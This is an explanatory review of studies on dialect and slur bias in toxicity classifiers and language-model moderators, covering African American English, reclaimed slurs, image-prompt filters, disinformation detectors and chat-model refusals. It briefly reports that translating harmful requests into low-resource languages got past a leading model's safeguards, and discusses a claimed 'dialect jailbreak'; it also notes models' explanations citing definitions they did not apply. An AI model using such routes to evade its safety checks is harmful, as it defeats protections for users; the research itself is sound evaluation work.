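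The headline numbers need careful reading because the tweets not labelled "offensive" include those labelled "hate speech". Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, counted the labels on tweets with an AAE probability of at least 60%. In the Davidson dataset, 98% of these tweets had one of the two harmful labels, and 4% had the "hate speech" label. So about 6% were not labelled "offensive", and roughly two-thirds of those were labelled "hate speech". Sap and colleagues may have used a different cutoff for AAE, but some of their 463 errors are probably tweets that annotators labelled "hate speech" and the classifier labelled "offensive".

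Halevy and colleagues also measured false positives on tweets with no harmful label of either kind. For a BERT classifier trained on four pooled datasets, the false-positive rate was 30.0% for AAE and 4.6% for standard English. The gap is about as wide as the one Sap and colleagues reported. The AAE estimate is rough because these datasets contain so few harmless AAE tweets. In the Davidson test set, only about 13 of 502 AAE tweets were labeled harmless, so a single tweet could change the false-positive rate there by nearly 8 percentage points.

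Sap and colleagues next ran their classifiers on tweets from outside the two datasets. On tweets collected by Blodgett and colleagues, the classifier trained on the Davidson data assigned the "offensive" label an average probability of 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the Founta data assigned the "abusive" label average probabilities of 24.6% and 11.4%, respectively.

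They also compared a few phrases in Perspective. "What's up, bro!" scored 0.07, and "Wussup" followed by the n-word ending in "-a" scored 0.90. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 0.95, although "his ass" can mean "him" in AAE. The phrases in each pair mean the same thing, so Perspective should have scored them similarly. But each AAE version contains a word that is often a slur or a swear word elsewhere, so the pairs measure Perspective's response to those words more than its response to AAE grammar. On 100,000 random tweets from the Blodgett collection, the correlation between AAE and Perspective's toxicity score was 0.06, compared with 0.31 on the Davidson dataset and 0.45 on the Founta dataset. Correlations shrink when one group is rare, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with a classifier that reacts mostly to loaded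 words, which are less common in ordinary tweets.

### Sampling, annotators and training

By Halevy and colleagues' count, about 20% of the tweets in the Davidson dataset are in AAE. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trace this high share to the search terms used to collect the tweets. Some terms common in AAE appeared on Twitter more often than the others on the list, so the search returned too many AAE tweets, all containing a listed term. A classifier built from this dataset is therefore trained on plenty of AAE with loaded words and hardly any everyday AAE.

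The search also affected the harmless examples. Hatebase lists "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", whose main meanings are harmless. As a result, a simple word-counting classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the dataset treated all three words as evidence that a tweet was not offensive.

Annotators are a second source of bias. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and politics rated the toxicity of posts and answered questions about their beliefs. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Annotators also need to know the language well. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and that nobody had checked how this affected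 the labels. A classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists still classified AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on the annotators' role, using 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of crowdworkers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its estimated dialect, and a third also saw whether its author was likely Black, white or Latino. For each tweet, five workers in each group said whether it could offend anyone, scored as 0 for "no", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1 for "yes". For AAE tweets, the mean score was 0.55 without extra information and 0.44 with either kind. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the author's likely race.

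When workers said whether a tweet offended them personally, the mean was lower even without extra information, at 0.33. Information about race reduced it to 0.25, and information about dialect made no statistically significant difference. The wording of the question therefore mattered more than the extra information. Asking annotators "could this offend anyone?" will produce many more offensive labels than asking "does this offend you?", even with the same tweets and similar annotators.

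Besides naming the dialect, the instructions told workers that the n-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE. The group that saw race also got worked examples with suggested answers. Some workers may have just followed these instructions or tried not to look prejudiced. The experiment is good evidence that the labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, but it can't establish which labels are correct. Even the informed workers, about three-quarters of whom were white, gave AAE tweets a mean rating of 0.44.

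Training then turns a tilt in the labels into a rule. A classifier that can recognise the dialect $d$ of a text $x$ will match its labels best if it combines two things, how often annotators gave that dialect a harmful label ($y = 1$) and what the rest of the wording suggests:

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x, d)}{P(y=0 \mid x, d)} = \frac{P(y=1 \mid d)}{P(y=0 \mid d)} \times \frac{P(x \mid y=1, d)}{P(x \mid y=0, d)}.$$

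In the Davidson dataset, 98% of African American English (AAE) tweets and 80% of standard English tweets are labelled harmful. The odds of a harmful label are therefore 0.98/0.02 = 49 for AAE and 0.80/0.20 = 4 for standard English. For the classifier to call an AAE tweet harmless, the rest of the tweet's wording has to favour "harmless" by more than 49 to 1, about twelve times the ratio needed for a standard English tweet. The classifier doesn't need to be told the dialect, because it can infer it from the words.

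Sap and colleagues' first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Almost every AAE tweet in its test data was labeled harmful, so the classifier usually matched the labels by calling nearly all of them offensive. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served AAE writers better.

### The same gap in other datasets and classifiers

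Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison with five labelled Twitter datasets, including the two above. They trained a simple classifier on each, using counts of words and short phrases, and ran the classifiers on tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. They call the two groups black-aligned and white-aligned because the estimator scores language and cannot identify a writer's race. The table gives the main labels.

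| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (activist annotators) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

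The Waseem and Hovy classifier's racism label was the only one applied more often to white-aligned tweets (0.3%) than to black-aligned tweets (0.1%), probably because most of the racist examples in its training data were anti-Muslim.

To see whether loaded words explained the gap, Davidson and colleagues then compared only tweets that contained the n-word ending in "-a", and separately only those that contained "bitch". Most of the differences shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled 41.8% of black-aligned tweets and 34.7% of white-aligned tweets offensive, and it labelled 57.8% and 64.5% hate speech. It therefore flagged more than 99% of these tweets in both groups as one or the other. The same was true of the classifier trained on the Founta data, and of both classifiers for tweets with "bitch". Once a tweet contained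 one of these words, its dialect and the rest of its content made little difference to whether it was flagged.

The classifier trained on the Davidson data gave a harmful label to 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Two words explain only part of this gap. The n-word ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, and did so only because of that word, the two words would account for about 3.3 points, less than a quarter of the gap. The rest must come from other swear words or from inoffensive features of AAE.

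Swearing probably accounts for a large part of classifiers' bias against African American English (AAE). *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022) reports that swear words affect how hate speech classifiers treat AAE, and Bose, Pandey and Fund broadly confirmed this when they reproduced the work. They found that the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the swear words, so it is hard to measure with a single number.

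Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested whether AAE expressions affect toxicity scores apart from swearing. They counted expressions from a dictionary of AAE in tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews, and scored the texts with Perspective and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity scorer. The highest-scoring fifth of tweets without an AAE expression got at least 0.25 from Perspective, compared with at least about 0.55 for the highest-scoring fifth of tweets with one or more. In all three kinds of text, AAE expressions were still associated with higher Perspective scores after adjustment for swearing, sexual words, grammar and other features. In the tweets, the coefficient was 0.22 for AAE expressions and 0.86 for swear words, with both counts rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Leaving out every text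 with a swear word did not change the overall results.

One of their examples contains no swear word. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24, while Detoxify gave them 0.03 and 0.76. The scores may have risen because "fuhgit" looks a little like an obscenity.

The dictionary, however, does a poor job of distinguishing African American English from other English. It matched the speech of African American interviewees 0.96 times per sentence and that of white interviewees in Ohio 0.97 times, so many of its entries must be ordinary English. Resende and colleagues' comparison of sentences with similar meanings is also loose. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more of the dictionary's expressions in 77% of pairs and fewer in 12%. But the pairs needed only a moderate similarity score to qualify, so some may be closer in topic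 than in meaning, and the count mixes toxicity scorers with tools that measure positive and negative sentiment.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard English. The mean toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English, and the mean "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005, respectively. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so the difference came from a minority of tweets with high scores. At every threshold between the two extremes, toxic-bert flagged more AAE tweets than standard English tweets.

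Ghimire's result helps explain what causes the bias, because toxic-bert learned from comments that Jigsaw collected without searching Twitter for Hatebase terms. Keyword searches may have made the bias worse in the Davidson and Founta datasets, but a classifier can become biased without them.

### Could the gap be real?

Sap and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues, and Ghimire all used the same estimator, which infers dialect from vocabulary. If the estimator raises a tweet's AAE score because of a swear word, and the classifier flags the tweet for the same word, AAE scores and toxicity flags will correlate even if the classifier treats AAE speakers fairly. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

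One test by Sap and colleagues avoids this circularity. They ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, including 3,184 white and 374 African American participants. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American writers and 13.5% for white writers, and the average probability of "abusive" was 10.8% and 7.4%. Both ratios are about 1.5, whereas the ratios based on the dialect estimator were above 2. Circularity may have inflated the larger ratios, but the gap between races should be smaller than the gap between dialects anyway, because African American writers use AAE in only some of their tweets.

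The comparisons on unlabelled tweets also assume that the average AAE tweet is no more toxic than the average tweet in standard English. Sap and colleagues state this openly, and Ghimire goes further and treats all 20,000 test tweets as harmless. No one had checked either assumption. But the rates in Davidson and colleagues' work suggest that a real difference could not explain much of the gap in flagging. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. The classifier trained on their data labelled 17.8% of black-aligned tweets abusive. Even if 3% of those tweets were abusive and the classifier caught them all, five out of six of its flags would be wrong. For a real difference to account for the whole gap, the share of abusive tweets would have to be almost 10 percentage points higher in the black-aligned group, which is more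 than three times the top of that estimate.

A better approach is to have AAE speakers decide what the tweets mean. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this for emotion detection, a different task with a similar problem, in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. They used 875 tweets from Los Angeles, and the final labels for tweets with many AAE features came only from African American annotators who speak AAE. By those labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the non-angry tweets with many AAE features, compared with 25% of those with few or none. Three other models' false-positive rates for anger were also more than twice as high for AAE. Differences in how angry the tweets really were cannot directly explain this gap, because each rate covers only tweets that the annotators had found free of anger.

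Dorn and colleagues also found that swear words and the n-word influenced the models, and annotators who didn't speak AAE, more than they influenced the AAE speakers. There were only three AAE-speaking annotators, and about a quarter of the AAE tweets had a label from just one of them, so the exact rates are uncertain. A classifier that mistakes AAE for anger also won't necessarily mistake it for abuse. Still, this is the strongest evidence that classifiers misread the dialect, because it does not treat outsiders' labels as the truth.

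### Wrong concept or wrong labels?

A classifier trained on biased labels will be biased if it learns them well. On this view, the classifiers in these studies accurately learned what a particular group of crowdworkers found offensive, and the people who chose the tweets, the workers and the question are at fault.

Biased labels can't be the whole explanation. A classifier that reproduced its labels perfectly would have no false positives in any dialect when scored against those labels, however biased they were. The false positives that Sap and colleagues and Halevy and colleagues counted are tweets that the classifier flagged but its own annotators had labelled inoffensive. The classifier couldn't distinguish these exceptions from other AAE tweets, so it best matched the labels by flagging nearly all AAE tweets as offensive. The errors came from both the biased labels, which linked AAE with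 offence, and the classifier's limited ability to interpret the tweets.

Other apparent errors come from wrong labels. Halevy and colleagues read 17 AAE tweets on which their AAE-adapted classifier disagreed with the annotators, and judged that the annotators had mislabelled six. One tweet, about living in the ghetto and eating cottage cheese three times a day, had been labelled toxic. The adapted classifier did not flag it, which was scored as a miss. On tweets like this, a classifier that correctly recognizes toxicity scores lower than one that reproduces the annotators' mistakes.

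Detoxify's score of 0.76 for "Cant fuhgit you" is a different kind of error. Few raters would probably call the phrase toxic, so the score is unlikely to reflect anyone's opinion, biased or not. The spelling alone seems to have raised it. Measuring how common each kind of error is would require AAE speakers to label a large sample of tweets for toxicity, as Dorn and colleagues' annotators did for emotion. Sap, Davidson, Resende, Ghimire and their colleagues had no such labels, so they could measure the gap between dialects but not how much of it came from bad labels and how much from shallow learning.

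## Testing language-model moderators on dialects and reclaimed slurs

Sap, Davidson and their colleagues trained small classifiers, mainly on rated tweets. Large language models are trained on far more text, so they are more likely to correctly interpret a slur used as a greeting or "his ass" used to mean "him". Several tests published in 2026 examine whether moderators built on such models still make the earlier classifiers' errors. They generally do, but the causes vary, and some apparent errors are cases where people disagree with one another.

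### Nine systems and 300 posts

Chance and Chang tested whether moderators can distinguish reclaimed slurs from hostile ones. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and "bitch". About half came straight from Twitter, and most of the rest from DynaHate, a dataset of messages that people wrote to fool classifiers.

The labels came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), a study of how communities read their own reclaimed words. Black, LGBTQ and women annotators judged posts containing a slur against their own group, assuming that the poster also belonged to it. They labeled each use of the slur as reclaimed to express pride, reclaimed to express camaraderie, or "neither". Chance and Chang merged the two reclaimed categories, treated "neither" as derogatory, and took the majority vote. This classified about 59% of the posts as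 reclaimed.

Four of the systems were dedicated moderators: OpenAI's moderation service, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. Four were general models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and a small chat model that the audit calls WildChat. Perspective was the baseline. All eight newer systems first appeared in 2024 or earlier, so the results don't describe the best models of late 2026.

Chance and Chang measured each system's agreement with the majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. Let $p_o$ be the share of posts on which the two labels match. Let $p_e$ be the share that would match if each side kept its own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Then

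$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. WildGuard, for example, matched the majority on 37% of posts. It flagged every reclaimed post (59% of the total), so its correct answers were all on derogatory posts, and it must have flagged about 59% + 37% = 96% of posts. Random labels in those proportions would match the majority on 0.96 × 0.41 + 0.04 × 0.59 = 41.7% of posts, so WildGuard's kappa was about (0.37 − 0.417) / (1 − 0.417) = −0.08.

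For the three slurs combined, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for "bitch". For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04.

WildGuard let through about a dozen posts, all of them derogatory, so an operator using it to moderate social media would have removed every reclaimed post in the set. Its developers designed it to check requests to a chatbot rather than tweets, so this result doesn't measure how well it does its intended job.

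Llama Guard 3 seems to have misapplied its own policy. It flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, though the policy defines hate as text that demeans or dehumanises people for a personal characteristic, which friendly uses don't do. It put nearly everything it flagged under hate, whether reclaimed or derogatory. OpenAI's service gave many reclaimed posts high scores for harassment or hate, and gave many derogatory posts with "bitch" hate scores near zero.

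Dedicated moderators were not consistently better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, the model it is based on, but GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's moderation service. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service did better, and only when the prompt included definitions.

### How far the annotators agreed

These results look less damning given how little the annotators agreed with one another. Chance and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators and, like kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a use was reclaimed at all, alpha was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The systems' kappas were also highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word.

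A majority vote is more reliable than a single vote, but only if the individual votes contain some signal. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability $R$ of the average of $k$ annotators whose individual agreement is $\rho$:

$$R = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

$R$ is roughly 0.71 for "bitch", which had nine annotators, and 0.39 for the f-word, which had six. Six annotators also judged the n-word posts, but they agreed no better than chance, so their majority vote is close to noise.

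Even a system that understood the n-word posts perfectly would therefore be likely to get a kappa near zero. Chance and Chang interpret the poor n-word results as a sign that moderation fails Black users most. That may well be true, but these labels can't establish it. WildGuard's flagging of nearly every post is a fault whichever posts are the reclaimed ones, because it shows that the system isn't distinguishing between uses.

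The annotators disagreed for understandable reasons. One took a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, which they thought mainly gay men had reclaimed. There were only 21 annotators, recruited through networks for AI researchers, so a broader group might disagree even more.

### Telling a moderator that reclaimed use is allowed

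If a moderator flags reclaimed slurs because its policy doesn't mention them, an operator could fix the problem by adding a sentence to the policy. Chance and Chang tried this with ShieldGemma, which takes its policy as text. They ran it on all 300 posts with the standard hate speech policy, then again with an added statement that reclaimed language is not a violation.

ShieldGemma's F1 for the "reclaimed" label rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. But the added sentence lowered the scores of derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, by an average of 0.06 and 0.13 respectively. For the n-word, the falls were almost equal, at 0.13 for derogatory posts and 0.15 for reclaimed ones. For "bitch", scores fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). ShieldGemma had become more lenient towards posts with slurs in general, and therefore more likely to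 miss real abuse.

Greater leniency raises F1 here because most of the posts are reclaimed. Labeling every post as reclaimed would give a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's improved score. Comparing ShieldGemma's AUC with and without the new sentence would show whether the sentence helped it distinguish the two uses.

The general models got a longer prompt, which defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had assumed this from the start, but the models' original prompt had no information about the author, so part of the original disagreement may have come from this difference. With the longer prompt, F1 rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. No system's overall kappa went above 0.30 under either prompt.

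The longer prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models repeated its vocabulary whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", which appears only in that prompt, became the most distinctive word in explanations for labelling a post with the n-word derogatory. Words the models had previously come up with themselves, such as "affectionately" for friendly uses of "bitch", disappeared. So an explanation that cites the right definition is poor evidence that the model applied it.

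Gemma 2 and WildChat had to choose which of eight contexts, such as sarcasm or quotation, the slur appeared in. Definitions raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 25% to 41% but lowered WildChat's from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, because WildChat used only three of the eight categories.

### When the meaning depends on the speaker

A defender of these systems could reply that nobody can tell how a slur is being used without knowing who wrote it. Chance and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking annotators whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether they would if the author were an outsider. For the n-word and the f-word, annotators tended to want fewer posts reported when they supposed that the author was a member. They showed no such tendency for "bitch", which people of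 all kinds use.

This puts a limit on any system that sees only the text. Suppose that the right label for a certain wording depends on whether the author belongs to the group, and that members write a share $q$ of the posts with that wording. The system must treat all of those posts alike, so its accuracy on them can be at most

$$\max(q,\ 1-q).$$

If members write 70% of the posts, the system can be at most 70% accurate, which it achieves by never flagging any of the posts. Better training can't raise this limit, but it can help the system choose the better guess, which may differ from one forum to another.

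Perspective scored posts containing the n-word as if their authors were outsiders, and it gave none of them an identity-attack score below 0.40. On average, its scores differed by 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report the post if an outsider wrote it, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if a group member did. The exact gaps mean little because the comparison assumes that Perspective's scores are properly calibrated, which is doubtful given how Jigsaw normalised them. However, the difference between the two gaps is large enough to be informative.

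However, the text often contains more evidence than this reply suggests. The writer of "I'm a big black b*tch and I love it!" is plainly talking about themselves. Perspective's score was 0.55 above the share of annotators who would report the post if a member of the group had written it. Another post called smoking 20 cigarettes at once insanity, using a British slang word for cigarettes that is also an anti-gay slur. Perspective's score for that post was 0.70 too high by the same measure. Correcting these errors doesn't require information about the author. Spelling can also help. One interviewee explained that the n-word signals malice more strongly when it ends in "-er" than when it ends in "-a".

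Disputes over whether a slur should be flagged are sometimes about policy. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested seven systems on 1.3 million computer-generated sentences, including some in the form "All [slur] are great people". According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful even in positive sentences, while the others gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Many people would object to such a sentence from a stranger, so a system that flags it could be correctly applying a strict rule.

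Misclassifying a reclaimed slur is convincing evidence of shallow reading only if the text alone makes the slur's meaning clear. The meaning is clear in HateCheck's reclaimed-slur messages, and many systems got those wrong too.

### Image prompts in five dialects

Dialect makes a cleaner test than reclaimed slurs, because a description of an unmade bed is harmless whoever writes it. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that check prompts for image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. The table shows the share of prompts in three of the dialects that were flagged by NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares prompts with a set of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

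| Filter | Prompts | Standard English | AAE | Chicano English | Jamaican English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Harmless | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 8.0% |
| NSFW-T | Harmful | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| LatentGuard | Harmless | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| LatentGuard | Harmful | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI moderation | Harmless | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | Harmful | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 25.4% |

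NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in standard English. It scored the unmade-bed prompt 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE. OpenAI's service hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt, but it missed slightly more harmful ones in dialect. The gap was larger in German, where it caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian.

Any unusual text might confuse a filter, so Kim and colleagues also tested standard prompts with random typos. They added typos until each prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version, as measured by a text-similarity model. The typos barely changed how many harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged, so something about the dialect versions must have raised its scores. Typos matched to AAE lowered the share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for AAE itself. For Jamaican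 English, the drops were 2.8 and 4.6 points. Unfamiliar spelling could therefore account for more than a third of the loss in AAE and about three-fifths of the loss in Jamaican English.

The weak point is the translations, which no native speaker checked. GPT-5.4 sometimes added slang that might itself trigger a filter. In the AAE versions, an exhausted boy became "tired as hell" and a dynamic jump became "a sick jump trick and stuff". Kim and colleagues had another model translate everything back and found little change in content. But for harmless prompts in Chicano English, where NSFW-T did worst, the average similarity to the original was 0.61, not far above the 0.56 for two unrelated prompts from the same category.

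### Disinformation in 50 dialects

In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) studied disinformation in 50 varieties of English. They used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite true and false texts about politics, health and other topics from nine existing datasets. The program has 189 grammar rules based on an atlas of English varieties, and it applies a rule more often if the feature is more common in the target dialect. For example, it changed "will join forces" to "finna join forces" and "the worst place" to "that most worst place". About 195,000 texts remained after automatic filtering.

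Rewriting by rule keeps the topic and the claim fixed, so a change in the verdict must come from the grammar. But the output, such as "Our democracys are", isn't what speakers would write, and the rules leave out most dialect vocabulary and conversational habits. The team also scored how well each text's features fitted the intended dialect, and the average was only 0.20 for human-written texts and 0.10 for AI-written ones.

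Ten of the 16 detectors were classifiers trained for the task. When Lucas and colleagues trained them on standard English only, most lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points of F1 on human-written texts in dialect. They lost nothing or improved on AI-written texts, perhaps because those contain other telltale patterns that the rewriting does not change. RoBERTa, an early language model similar to BERT, did far worse on a mixture of the two, where its miss rate rose by 27 percentage points.

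The other six were general language models with no extra training, and they did worse still. The best, Mistral-7B, had an F1 of 78.3% in dialect, while the best trained classifiers reached about 97%. Lucas and colleagues also report that Mistral-7B missed 99.3% of the disinformation in dialect. The two figures can't describe the same answers, because the F1 is an average over the "real" and "fake" labels, and a system that misses 99.3% of the fakes can't score above about 51%. All six models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they would be a poor guide to leading models even if the figures agreed.

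Testing on disinformation may also exaggerate the problem. A detector given only the text can't check whether cold weather causes flu, so it has to rely heavily on style. Threats and insults are usually easier to recognise from the text alone.

### What errors in both directions reveal

Some classifiers flag too many harmless posts written in dialect, while others miss more of the harmful ones. Treating dialect as a sign of hostility would explain only the first error, so it can't be the only cause. Unfamiliar wording can also hide the cues a classifier uses to recognise harm. As a result, one system may remove a speaker's harmless posts and another may give the same speaker less protection.

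Looking at both error rates for a single system helps to separate a shift in scores from a loss of understanding. Suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless texts each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If a filter flags a share $h$ of harmful texts and a share $f$ of harmless ones, its AUC is then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

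where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Real scores only roughly fit this assumption, but it allows an estimate from the rates in the table. For NSFW-T, the estimated AUC is 0.87 in standard English and 0.88 in AAE.

NSFW-T therefore distinguished harmful AAE prompts from harmless ones about as well as it did for standard prompts, but the dialect's surface form raised all the AAE scores. A higher threshold for AAE would bring the false-positive rate back down with little loss in detection. In Chicano English, the estimated AUC falls to 0.73, and changing the threshold could not make up for that, although poor translations may partly explain the drop.

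After training on standard English, the disinformation detectors missed more human-written disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects. After training only on dialect texts, they instead flagged more true texts in 43 dialects, and after training on both, they did so in all 50. When Lucas and colleagues added standard English to RoBERTa's dialect training data, it went from flagging too much to missing too much. The test texts had the same meaning throughout, so the detectors must have been using dialect grammar as a cue, and the mix of training texts determined which label they associated with it.

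Lucas and colleagues also report that 81% of the false positives caused by dialect had a confidence above 0.95, and conclude that recalibration would not help. High confidence alone doesn't support that conclusion, because an overconfident detector can still rank texts in the right order. The AUC for each dialect would show how accurate the ranking is.

### Refusals, dialect and stated identity

Dialect could also affect whose requests a chat model refuses. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models about 2,200 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked them to complete each in one sentence. In some versions, the user stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this." In others, the user stated no identity but gave the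 instruction in AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The openings were always in standard English.

Qwen 3 never refused. The table shows how often Gemma 3 did.

| Form of the request | Refusals |
|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 28.9% |
| States that the user is White | 20.7% |
| States that the user is Singaporean | 18.8% |
| AAE, no stated identity | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 4.5% |
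| Singlish, no stated identity | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías describe the low refusal rates for dialect as a "dialect jailbreak". A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safety training. Dialect greatly reduced refusals compared with a stated identity, but only Singlish reduced them compared with the plain request. The AAE instruction led to slightly more refusals than the plain request, a difference small enough to be chance. The sentence openings were harmless, so the experiment can't show that dialect helps anyone get harmful answers.

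Only 38 of the 1,743 "refusals" were explicit. In the rest, Gemma 3 asked for the full prompt or for more context because it had been given only half a sentence, so most weren't safety decisions. Gemma 3 explicitly refused the user described as White 15 times and the user described as Black 7 times.

Changing "White" to "Black" in the user's introduction raised Gemma 3's refusal rate by 8 percentage points, although the task and every other word were the same. This is good evidence that the model is sensitive to that single word. But stating a White identity raised the rate by 16 points over the plain request, so about two-thirds of the 24-point increase for Black users came from adding a personal introduction of any kind.

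### Larger and newer models

No published test appears to cover how models released in 2026 judge harm in English dialects. Wang and Song's HateCheck results for current models covered reclaimed slurs, on which the models still made errors, but not dialect. Training on more text may not be enough to close the performance gap on dialect, because African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, according to research that Haq and Saldías cite.

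The closest evidence for larger models comes from sentiment classification. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. A language model translated each tweet into standard English, and six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labelled both versions positive, negative or neutral. The labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

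Some of those differences could come from bad translations, so the translator also turned each standard version back into AAE. The check counts only tweets whose original and back-translation get the same label and whose back-translation AAE speakers judged natural. For Gemma 3, the share of differing labels fell only from 15.1% to 13.4%, so translation errors explain little of the difference in that model. A moderator that misjudges the mood of a tweet has less information for judging harm, even though a change from neutral to negative doesn't mean the tweet was wrongly labeled abusive.

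Language models don't always give more unsafe answers to requests in dialect. *SalamahBench* (2026) put the same harmful requests to Arabic language models in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. One model, ALLaM, gave unsafe answers slightly less often in four of the five varieties than in the standard language, and 0.9 percentage points more often in Moroccan Arabic. Across the regional varieties, its unsafe answers were less common than in the standard language in nine of eleven harm categories, but more common for intellectual property and for suicide and self-harm.

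## Testing in low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training models. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages are low-resource, including some with tens of millions of speakers. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hausa has about 77 million speakers but only 630 megabytes of text in a large web collection. For Wolof, with 5 million speakers, the figure is 5 megabytes.

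Studies published in 2023 found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages could bypass a leading model's safeguards. Researchers have since measured how often classifiers and chat models make mistakes in these languages, and the results vary considerably between systems.

Poor moderation in these languages can have serious consequences, and Sabadin and colleagues cite two cases. Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR, which concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta's moderation systems had failed to deal properly with posts targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms had amplified those posts. Moderation depends on staff and policy as well as classifiers, so neither case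 shows how much a better classifier would have helped.

### Five systems in eleven languages

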